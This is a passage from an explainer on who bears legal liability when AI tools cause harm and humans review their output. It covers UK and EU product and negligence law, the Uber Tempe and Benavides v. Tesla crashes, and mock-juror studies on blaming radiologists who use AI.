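If no doctor is involved, the patient's main claim is against the trust, which can't delegate its duty to patients to the company that supplied the tool. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the statement, adds that the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if the trust took all reasonable steps. English courts normally treat this kind of duty as a duty to ensure that care is taken, so the patient would probably still have to show that someone, such as the developer, was careless. The trust could then claim a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability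 (Contribution) Act 1978.

The patient could also sue the developer. In the statement's example, the developer of a tool that reads scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, to be hard for radiologists to detect and to cause harm. The doctor's absence also strengthens the case against the trust because, according to the statement, a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output is probably negligent.

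**With a doctor**, the patient keeps all of these claims and gains one against the doctor, who also owes them a duty of care. Under the Bolam test, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts that courts will keep using this test when doctors rely on AI. If the kidney result was on the screen and any competent doctor would have noticed the overdose, the patient should win, provided they can prove that a proper check would probably have prevented the injury.

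| | No reviewer | A doctor approves each dose |
|---|---|---|
| Who owed the patient a duty | The trust, and possibly the developer | The trust, the doctor, and possibly the developer |
| What the patient must prove | Carelessness by the trust or the developer, which caused the overdose | The same, or that the doctor approved a dose a competent doctor would have stopped |
| Whom the patient can sue | The trust and the developer | The trust, the doctor and the developer |
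| Who normally pays the patient | The trust | The trust, including for the doctor's mistake |
| Who may have to reimburse the trust | The developer | The developer |

The trust pays for the doctor's mistake because it is vicariously liable as the employer. If the developer was careless as well, the patient can normally collect the full £300,000 from either. Suppose the court holds the trust 60% responsible and the developer 40%. The trust can pay the patient in full and then claim £120,000 from the developer. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the trust bears that share too.

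The doctor's approval mainly changes what the patient has to prove. A patient who claims an ordinary medical mistake needs evidence from another doctor, which courts hear routinely, while one who claims the software was badly designed may need its test results and records of how the developer built it.

But the doctor's involvement can also weaken the patient's case. If the screen didn't show the kidney result and the doctor had good reason to trust the tool, Clyde & Co expects the claim against the doctor to fail. The patient would then have to claim against the tool's developer or supplier, which may be harder when a doctor was involved. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. But according to A&O Shearman's summary, courts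 may struggle to hold AI companies liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops.

### When approval does protect someone else

In the United States, the **learned intermediary rule** protects makers of prescription drugs and medical devices. A manufacturer normally has to warn users about a product's dangers, but under this rule it can warn the doctor instead of the patient. If the dosing software came with a clear warning not to use it for patients with kidney failure, and the doctor ignored the warning, the developer could argue that it had met its duty to warn. It couldn't make that argument if the software controlled the pump directly, with no doctor involved. Courts haven't settled how far the rule extends to software.

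The rule covers only the duty to warn. It doesn't excuse software that calculates doses wrongly or protect a manufacturer whose warning was inadequate. In *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada held the maker of a ruptured breast implant liable because it hadn't properly warned the surgeon about the risk. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) notes that the UK taskforce cites the case as an example of liability divided between a doctor and a supplier.

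An **intervening cause** is a later event that breaks the causal link between a mistake and the harm, so the person who made the mistake is no longer liable. The developer might argue that the doctor's approval was such an event. This argument is usually weak, because the doctor was there to catch errors and any sensible developer knows that doctors miss some. It would be much stronger if the software had warned that the dose was twice the safe limit and the doctor had overridden the warning for no medical reason.

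A hospital or developer might instead argue that the software's own unpredictable behaviour broke the link. The UK statement compares an autonomous AI system to a child, Mandagere explains, and courts usually don't treat a child's actions as breaking the chain, even deliberate ones. (California's AB 316 also restricts defences based on an AI system's autonomy.)

**Contracts** can pass the final cost to someone else through an indemnity, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. The developer might promise to cover the trust for any defect in the software, or the trust might promise to cover the developer for any dose that a doctor approved. Under the second clause, the trust would bear the whole £300,000 even if a court found the developer 40% responsible, so the doctor's approval would save the developer £120,000. The belief that reviewers take over liability is probably closest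 to the truth here, though the liability moves to the reviewer's employer.

A&O Shearman warns that a developer that builds a tool on another company's general-purpose model may be liable to its customers but unable to recover its losses from the model's supplier.

None of this reduces the patient's claim, since the patient didn't sign the contract. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business also can't exclude its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. Purely financial losses are different because the victim is often a customer who did sign. For example, JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

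### How much review the law demands

If a hospital has no reviewer, or a hurried one, a court may have to decide whether reasonable care required more. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American case about a missing human monitor. A tug's crew set a barge adrift in New York harbour, and it leaked and sank with its cargo of government-owned flour. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. Someone on board could have reported the leak in time to save the barge, so the court had to decide whether its owner was partly to blame.

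Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is due when its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss:

B < P × L

Hand held that the owner should have had an attendant on board during daylight working hours. The owner therefore bore part of the loss, but the companies responsible for setting the barge adrift were still liable.

A reviewer catches only some errors, so the probability in the formula must be the error probability times the catch rate, which is the risk that review removes. The test then matches the break-even rule for reviews, except that the loss must include the victim's losses as well as the company's. The costs and catch rates that determine whether review is efficient therefore also help determine whether omitting it is negligent.

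Suppose the software gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, a wrong dose causes an average loss of £20,000, and a doctor's check costs £4. If doctors catch half of the wrong doses, each check prevents an average loss of £10, so the formula requires the hospital to have doctors check. If they catch only 15%, each check prevents an average loss of £3, and the formula doesn't require it.

A careful hospital would still install an automatic limit that blocked 60% of wrong doses at a cost of 10p per dose, because it would prevent an average loss of £12 per dose. With the limit in place, only 0.4 doses in 1,000 would be wrong, and a doctor who caught half of those would prevent an average loss of £4 per check, which is what the check costs. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot. If the doctor caught only 5% of them, as Anthropic's testers did with the dangerous commands that its classifier had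 missed, each check would prevent an average loss of 40p.

Evidence of a low catch rate can therefore help either side. A hospital could use it to argue that it didn't need a reviewer, while a patient could use it to argue that the hospital knew its reviews weren't working and should have added an automatic limit. A hospital that measured a catch rate of 15% and still relied on review alone would have trouble defending itself.

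Courts rarely have numbers this good. English judges weigh similar factors without using the formula, and in medicine both English and American courts rely heavily on what competent professionals do. The UK taskforce follows that approach in its view that a professional who fails to oversee AI output is probably negligent. Under this approach, professionals may have to review AI output in some cases where review prevents little harm, at least until professional practice reflects the evidence on catch rates.

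### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the cost test, a victim gets nothing if the precaution that would have saved them was too expensive to be required. Strict liability allows some of these victims to be compensated. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 moved its start by a day, so it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

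The directive defines software as a product, whether it is built into a machine or supplied separately. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that sells another firm's product under its own name and an organisation that develops a product for its own use. A hospital that builds its own dosing software could therefore be liable as the manufacturer.

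In the UK, strict liability probably doesn't cover pure software. The patient might therefore have a strict liability claim if the dosing software came installed in the pump, but not if it ran on the hospital's website. The Law Commission planned to consult in late 2026 on changing this.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Several rules make this easier:

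- **Disclosure.** If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. The order has to be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction.
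- **Presumed cause.** If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- **Technical complexity.** If the patient still faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its effect, for example because the software is too complex, the court presumes whatever the patient has shown to be likely.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It also has defences, such as proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science at the time. But proving that the defect appeared after the sale is no defence if it came from a software update under the developer's control.

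Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability for injuries covered by the directive isn't reduced when someone else's act or omission, such as a reviewer's approval, also contributes to the harm. If the software is defective and the doctor carelessly approves the dose, the patient can still claim full compensation from the developer. The developer may then seek a contribution from the hospital if national law allows it. Only the fault of the patient, or of someone the patient is responsible for, can reduce the patient's claim.

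The doctor's role may still affect whether the software was defective. The developer could argue that it sold the tool as an aid for doctors who check each dose, and that it was safe when used that way. The patient could reply that courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and that it is easy to foresee a busy doctor accepting almost every recommendation. The research on automation bias supports the patient's argument, but the directive doesn't specify how courts should treat it.

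### What the directive leaves out

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data. They can also claim wages lost because of an injury. They can't claim for property used only for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, or purely financial losses. Companies can't claim for their own losses.

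So a person has no claim under it if an AI system wrongly refuses them a loan, rejects them for a job or accuses them of fraud. They may have a claim under other laws, such as the GDPR or laws against discrimination, but they need to prove a breach.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped some of these people by making fault-based claims about AI easier to prove. In the October 2026 debate that Stanciuc covered, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, and one called for a new law that also covers the testing and development of AI. The centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on amending the AI Act replied that the Act was already a full rulebook.

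National laws were also running late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted the member states' progress less than four months before the deadline:

| Progress in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Twelve, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
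| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some states have probably finished since. According to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), Germany's parliament held its first reading in March, and the law is due to take effect on 9 December. A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a state has put it into national law, so a patient in Dublin may have to wait for the strict liability claim the directive provides for, or ask an Irish court to read existing law in line with it as far as possible.

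The rules will also differ between countries. Finland won't let manufacturers use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden also word the requirement that a claimant face "excessive difficulties" less strictly, and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

### Who was really in control

Fault-based claims depend on what the reviewer could have done. In *When Humans Retain the Signature but Lose Control* (2026), Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta examines this in Spanish and French law. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), the article proposes four conditions for real control: access to the relevant information, an understanding of how the system works in practice, a real chance to contradict it, and the power to intervene.

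For the doctor in the example, that means seeing the kidney result, knowing that the software sometimes ignores such results, being free to disagree without trouble from management, and being able to stop the pump. If the screen hid the result, the doctor signed the decision but didn't control it. Silva Urdaneta doesn't conclude that the hospital or the developer is then automatically liable. A court has to determine who controlled the conditions that mattered. That could be the developer, if it designed the screen, or the hospital, if it switched off the display of test results to save space.

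Silva Urdaneta's four conditions resemble those of Sterz and colleagues but leave out attention and motivation. That makes sense in a test of fault, because Silva Urdaneta asks separately whether the person used the control they had. An exhausted doctor may meet all four conditions and still approve the overdose. But exhaustion isn't always the doctor's fault. If the hospital gave the doctor 400 doses to check in a shift, a court should consider that workload when it decides whether the doctor had a real possibility of disagreeing.

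Silva Urdaneta also argues that poor oversight doesn't create liability unless it caused the harm, and suggests that a court may sometimes treat the harm as a lost chance, so catch rates can directly affect compensation. Suppose a careful doctor would have had a 40% chance of noticing the overdose, and the patient's loss is €300,000. A French court can award damages for the lost chance, here 40% of the loss (€120,000). An English court generally requires proof that careful treatment would probably have prevented the injury, so the patient would get nothing from the doctor or from the trust as the doctor's employer. If the chance were 60%, the French award would be €180,000 and the English patient would recover the full loss. In practice, courts would consider how visible the particular error was as well as the average catch rate.

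This approach is fairer to reviewers than looking at who signed, and it gives organisations a reason to equip them properly. But it is hard to apply because each condition is a matter of degree, with no clear point at which control becomes real. Patients can rarely see who designed the screen or set the workload, so the test works best where courts can force companies to disclose their records. Spanish and French rules on evidence and employers' liability can also lead to different results on the same facts.

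### Can a penalty keep oversight real?

Like the patient, a hospital that buys a service can't see whether the supplier's human review is any good. It can ask the supplier to promise a large payment if the review fails. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models how large a payment courts will enforce. The model covers only penalties that companies agree to in contracts, not regulators' fines or a patient's damages.

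Suppose a hospital buys scan readings from a company that uses AI and promises that capable radiologists back it up. Errors can't always be proved, so a penalty equal to the hospital's loss would undercompensate it on average. If *v* is the loss and θ is the chance that someone can prove an error, the penalty has to be at least *v*/θ.

Bauer assumes that errors are harder to prove when the AI that produces the work and the AI that checks it share weaknesses. For remote scan reading, the model starts with a 78% chance of proving an error. If shared weaknesses reduce that by 40%, the chance falls to 0.78 × 0.6, or about 47%. The penalty must then be about 2.1 times the loss, or €21,400 for a loss of €10,000. A company without good radiologists couldn't afford to promise to pay that penalty, so a hospital can treat the promise as evidence that the company's radiologists are good.

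Courts may refuse to enforce a contractual penalty. Since the UK Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Cavendish v Makdessi*, English courts strike down a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that if a court accepts human backup as a legitimate interest, it will enforce a penalty of up to four times the loss, and otherwise only the loss itself. Bauer also assumes that a court accepts this interest only if the penalties people expect to be enforceable are large enough to separate good suppliers from bad ones. The size needed differs from case to case.

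This makes the limit depend on expectations about the limit. If *m* is the multiple of the loss that companies expect courts to enforce, and F(*m*) is the share of cases in which that multiple is large enough, the next expected multiple is

1 + 3 × F(*m*)

With Bauer's figures for England, the result depends on whether companies start by expecting penalties above or below about 1.77 times compensation. From a starting value of 2, the formula gives 2.38, then 3.12, and ends at 4. From 1.6, it gives 1.23 and then 1, which is plain compensation, and no supplier can use a penalty that low to prove that its oversight is real. In the model, the same collapse can begin when insurers withdraw cover for AI, because a supplier can't credibly promise money it doesn't have. If the cover stays too low for long enough, restoring it doesn't bring the larger penalties back.

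Bauer proved the core logic with the proof checker Lean, including that expectations, once below the dividing line, stay there unless conditions become better than they were before the shock. The model's weak point is its assumption that judges will accept human backup as a legitimate interest. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has done so, and notes that a single ruling against it would remove the larger penalties from the model. The multiple of four comes from one dispute over default interest on a loan, and the dividing line moves between about 1.6 and 2.2 when the inputs change. Companies can avoid the penalty rules, for example with a price that falls when the service is poor, and Bauer shows that the damage from a collapse can't exceed the cost of drafting such a contract.

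Under the model, a hospital has good reason to ask for more than its expected loss when failures are hard to prove. The model is much less reliable for predicting what an English judge would enforce.

### What review adds as evidence

Even when a human reviewer doesn't change who pays, they can make it easier to find out what happened. The patient in the example gets a named person to question, a record of what that person saw and did, and a reason for the decision. If the doctor says the dose was right because the patient had a high risk of clots, an expert can judge whether that makes sense for someone with failing kidneys.

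Clyde & Co advises clinicians who use chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient, and why they agreed with it. Such a note is evidence of how careful the doctor was, so it can help or harm the defence. According to Mandagere, the UK statement suggests that the court may give the patient's evidence the benefit of the doubt if a professional should have recorded a decision about whether an output was reliable but didn't.

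Silva Urdaneta treats records as evidence of control rather than as a form of control. A log showing that a doctor clicked "approve" at 9:14 proves that someone was there, but not that they could have known the dose was wrong.

The doctor's explanation isn't fully reliable either. A doctor may sincerely describe an independent judgment that they never made, much as the clinicians in the knee-scan study didn't believe that the AI had misled them. Software can sometimes provide better evidence, because an expert can rerun it with the kidney result included and see whether the dose changes. This only works if the hospital has kept the same version and the original inputs.

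Hospitals also have to keep records for as long as patients can sue. Under the product liability directive, a patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and normally up to ten years overall. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months, the AI Act's minimum, could have no logs to use as evidence when a patient sues.

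## Whom courts and juries blame

Liability rules leave a lot to judgment. A court has to decide what a careful doctor or driver would have noticed, and a jury may have to divide fault between a person and a company in percentages. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that such judgments tend to put too much blame on whoever was closest to the machine.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation. Elish thinks this effect can be accidental or intended.

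One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It began with a clogged filter, and the plant's managers had ignored earlier trouble with those filters. A valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the operators the water level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described the systemic problems but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

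Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but argues that they got more blame than their control over the plant justified. This claim is hard to test because it requires first working out how much blame they deserved. Elish relies on a few famous accidents, so the article can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. The article opens with a then-recent crash in Arizona, for which investigators later published unusually detailed records.

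### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel as a human on the loop, to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and a driver-facing camera. The timings come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

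| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
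| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1.0 | Still holding back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts to slow the car gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez takes over | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane, when she was walking across the road.

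Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When the software calculated that only hard braking could prevent a crash, it waited a second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. It didn't alert the driver during that second. If the software could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limits, the car slowed gently, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

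Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. With ideal sensors, its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

The alarm came too late to help, because the car covered only about 12 feet in the remaining 0.2 seconds. But an attentive driver wouldn't have needed it. At 44 mph, the car needed about 170 feet to stop, assuming a 1.5-second reaction time and the braking that police calculated for that road. The car covered that distance in about 2.6 seconds at 44 mph, and Herzberg was already on the road 5.6 seconds before impact. In a test four days later, under the same lighting, an officer driving slowly could see a person at the roadside from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an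 attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Vasquez was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. A streaming service's records showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the show was on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

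Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. She had working brakes, a clear view and enough time, so she had causal power and epistemic access, the first two conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. It is less clear that she met another condition, self-control. She had driven this route 73 times with the software in control, and the NTSB describes long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

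Uber could have planned for a lapse in its operator's attention. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one less than five months before the crash, while General Motors' Cruise used two. Uber had never reprimanded Vasquez, and had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Vasquez was at fault for not looking, but Uber's test programme relied almost entirely on one person's attention to prevent a fatal software error.

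### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. It also listed where Herzberg crossed and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. These findings have no legal force. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages.

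Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. In September 2020 they charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a felony, in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame because a crash was a matter of time with only one person in the car, and the prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only".

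Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, although people sometimes cite the case as one in which the company escaped all liability. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether Uber was legally liable to the family. If they had sued, Vasquez's inattention would probably have helped their case, because Uber, as her employer, would have been vicariously liable for it.

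Elish's metaphor therefore fits the criminal outcome much better than the civil one, because Vasquez took the criminal blame but Uber still had to pay. A criminal case against a driver is also easier to prove than one against the company. Video can show one person looking down, whereas the decision to delay braking for a second may have involved dozens of engineers and managers, none of whom intended any harm. California prosecutors also charged a driver after a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a red light in 2019 and killed two people. NHPR describes the case as probably the first felony prosecution of a motorist using a partly automated system.

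### Benavides v. Tesla

A private motorist isn't the carmaker's employee, so the carmaker isn't vicariously liable for the motorist's mistakes. The victim has to show that something was wrong with the car or its warnings.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

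Tesla's manuals told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should also have made the car safer for drivers who weren't. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, they identified three missing features:

- a geographic limit that would have kept Autopilot off roads like this one
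- a camera that checked whether the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

They also said that Autopilot had detected the Tahoe and failed to warn McGee, as Fortune (2025) reported before the trial.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, and Tesla owes 33% of that, about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. These figures come from Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

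As Elish would expect, the jury put most of the blame on the nearest person, the driver. It evidently accepted that a driver can be mainly at fault for looking away while the manufacturer is still at fault for how it designed or described the car. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can tell which of the missing features persuaded this one.

Because of McGee's share of the fault, Tesla doesn't have to pay about $86 million of the compensation, a sum few private drivers could pay. Under the EU's new product liability directive, the driver's fault would not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective car owed the victims. With the same 67/33 split, the manufacturer could then owe all of the compensation and have a claim against the driver for the driver's share. A driver can therefore be a more effective financial crumple zone for the manufacturer in Florida than in the EU.

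The division of blame also depended on evidence that Tesla held. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for deliberate violations. McGee's mistake was easy to establish because he admitted it. If a company controls the records of what its software did, a jury may hear a full account of the person's errors and very little about the system's.

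The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the case as pending.

The Chamber argues that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could have caused other accidents when cars braked for hazards that weren't there. Florida law judges a product by the technology available when the manufacturer built it, so the argument deserves weight. The argument is stronger against automatic braking than against a geographic limit, which would have made Autopilot unavailable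 on that road before McGee dropped his phone.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable. The plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, but Florida allows punitive damages only for misconduct close to criminal. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, points to *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case. The foundation wants the court to remove the punitive award or limit it to Tesla's compensatory damages. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama and Georgia, wants the whole verdict thrown out or, failing that, the punitive award limited to three times the compensatory damages.

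| Outcome of the appeal | Tesla's approximate total |
|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $243 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times compensation | $170 million |
| Punitive damages limited to the amount of compensation | $85 million |
| No punitive damages | $43 million |
| Tesla not liable | Nothing |

### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Trials like these are rare, and each has its own facts. To isolate AI's effect on blame, the psychologist Michael Bernstein and co-authors wrote short descriptions of invented malpractice cases and varied one detail at a time.

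For the first study, which *NEJM AI* published in 2025, 1,334 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. Some read about a stroke patient with a brain bleed, others about an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions. In the first, the radiologist had no AI. In the other four, an AI had either missed the problem too or found it, with or without information about how often such results from the AI are wrong. Participants then decided whether the radiologist was liable. In the brain-bleed case, the results were approximately these:

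| Version of the case | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned its error rate | 34% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned its error rate | 49% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the case. The share of people who blamed the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. When the AI also missed the bleed, 50% blamed the radiologist, compared with 56% when there was no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

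The penalty has a plausible explanation. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on why jurors struggle to forgive a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it themselves. That is partly hindsight, but when an AI has flagged the abnormality, the radiologist had a warning before the patient was harmed and rejected it.

Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist in both situations, probably for different reasons. If jurors learn that many of the AI's alarms are false, ignoring one looks more reasonable. If they learn that the AI rarely clears a scan that shows a bleed, they may conclude that this bleed was hard to see. In the chest case, the AI penalty appeared again, but error rates made less difference.

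The second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, reused the brain-bleed case with 282 new participants. In both versions of the case, the AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleed. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other twice, before and after seeing it.

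In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) thought the radiologist had failed in their duty to the patient when there was a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when there were two. The difference is about 22 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. The 52.9% is close to the 56% that the first study found without AI, so a second reading may remove most of the added blame associated with AI, though comparing separate experiments is risky.

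A second reading takes time but lowers perceived liability for the same mistake, so a hospital might pay for it even if it never helped a patient. Suppose, with invented figures, that the second reading takes two minutes and costs $8, and that one scan in 50,000 leads to a jury trial over a missed bleed, with $2 million at stake. If the second reading lowers the patient's chance of winning by 22 percentage points, the hospital's side saves an average of $8.80 per scan, slightly more than the reading costs. Injured patients would otherwise have received that money.

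Patients gain only if the extra reading also prevents errors, which is plausible because forming a view first reduces anchoring. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that Bernstein and colleagues expect this benefit but present it as theoretical. Jurors may also be right to see two readings as more careful than one. The study didn't measure accuracy, and it tested only a radiologist whose two readings agreed. A record showing that the radiologist first saw the bleed and then dismissed it because the AI's result was negative would probably look much worse than a single reading.

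Each participant read a short written case and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and then argue with each other. Discussion could widen the gap between the two versions. If twelve people with the views of the single-reading group simply voted, a majority would side with the patient 94% of the time. With the views of the double-reading group, a majority would do so 47% of the time, and the vote would be tied another 22% of the time.

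Expert witnesses could instead reduce this penalty. The patient's expert might show that any competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, however many times they looked. The radiologist's expert could explain how often the AI raises false alarms, and a competent defence lawyer would normally make sure the jury heard this. The 73% in the first study may therefore overstate the penalty in a real trial.

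The participants also had only one defendant to judge, so they couldn't assign part of the fault to the hospital or the AI's developer, as the Florida jury did with Tesla. These experiments therefore can't test Elish's claim that people blame the operator instead of the organisation behind the system. The experiments also left out a judge's instructions on the law and questions such as whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved the patient. In England, judges decide medical negligence cases without a jury. Even in the US, most malpractice claims settle out of court, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, so jurors' attitudes matter mostly because lawyers and insurers try to predict them.

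### Does fear of blame make reviewers agree with the AI?

The AI penalty affects radiologists who expect it, even if they never lose a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote both studies, argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." This caution causes unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

Suppose an AI flags a spot on a scan and the radiologist thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that it is dangerous. A follow-up scan costs $600, and missing a dangerous spot would cause $100,000 of harm. The follow-up prevents an average loss of $200, so it isn't worth $600. But the radiologist doesn't pay for the scan and might be sued for skipping it if the AI turned out to be right, so ordering it is the safe choice for the radiologist at almost any probability.

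The mock-juror results suggest that this pressure is stronger when the AI flags a bleed than when it doesn't. Jurors blamed a radiologist more for missing a bleed if the AI had flagged it, but blamed the radiologist little less, if at all, if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who understood this would accept too many of the AI's alarms but would have no strong reason to trust it when it found nothing. Fear of blame could then lead to more false alarms without more missed diagnoses.

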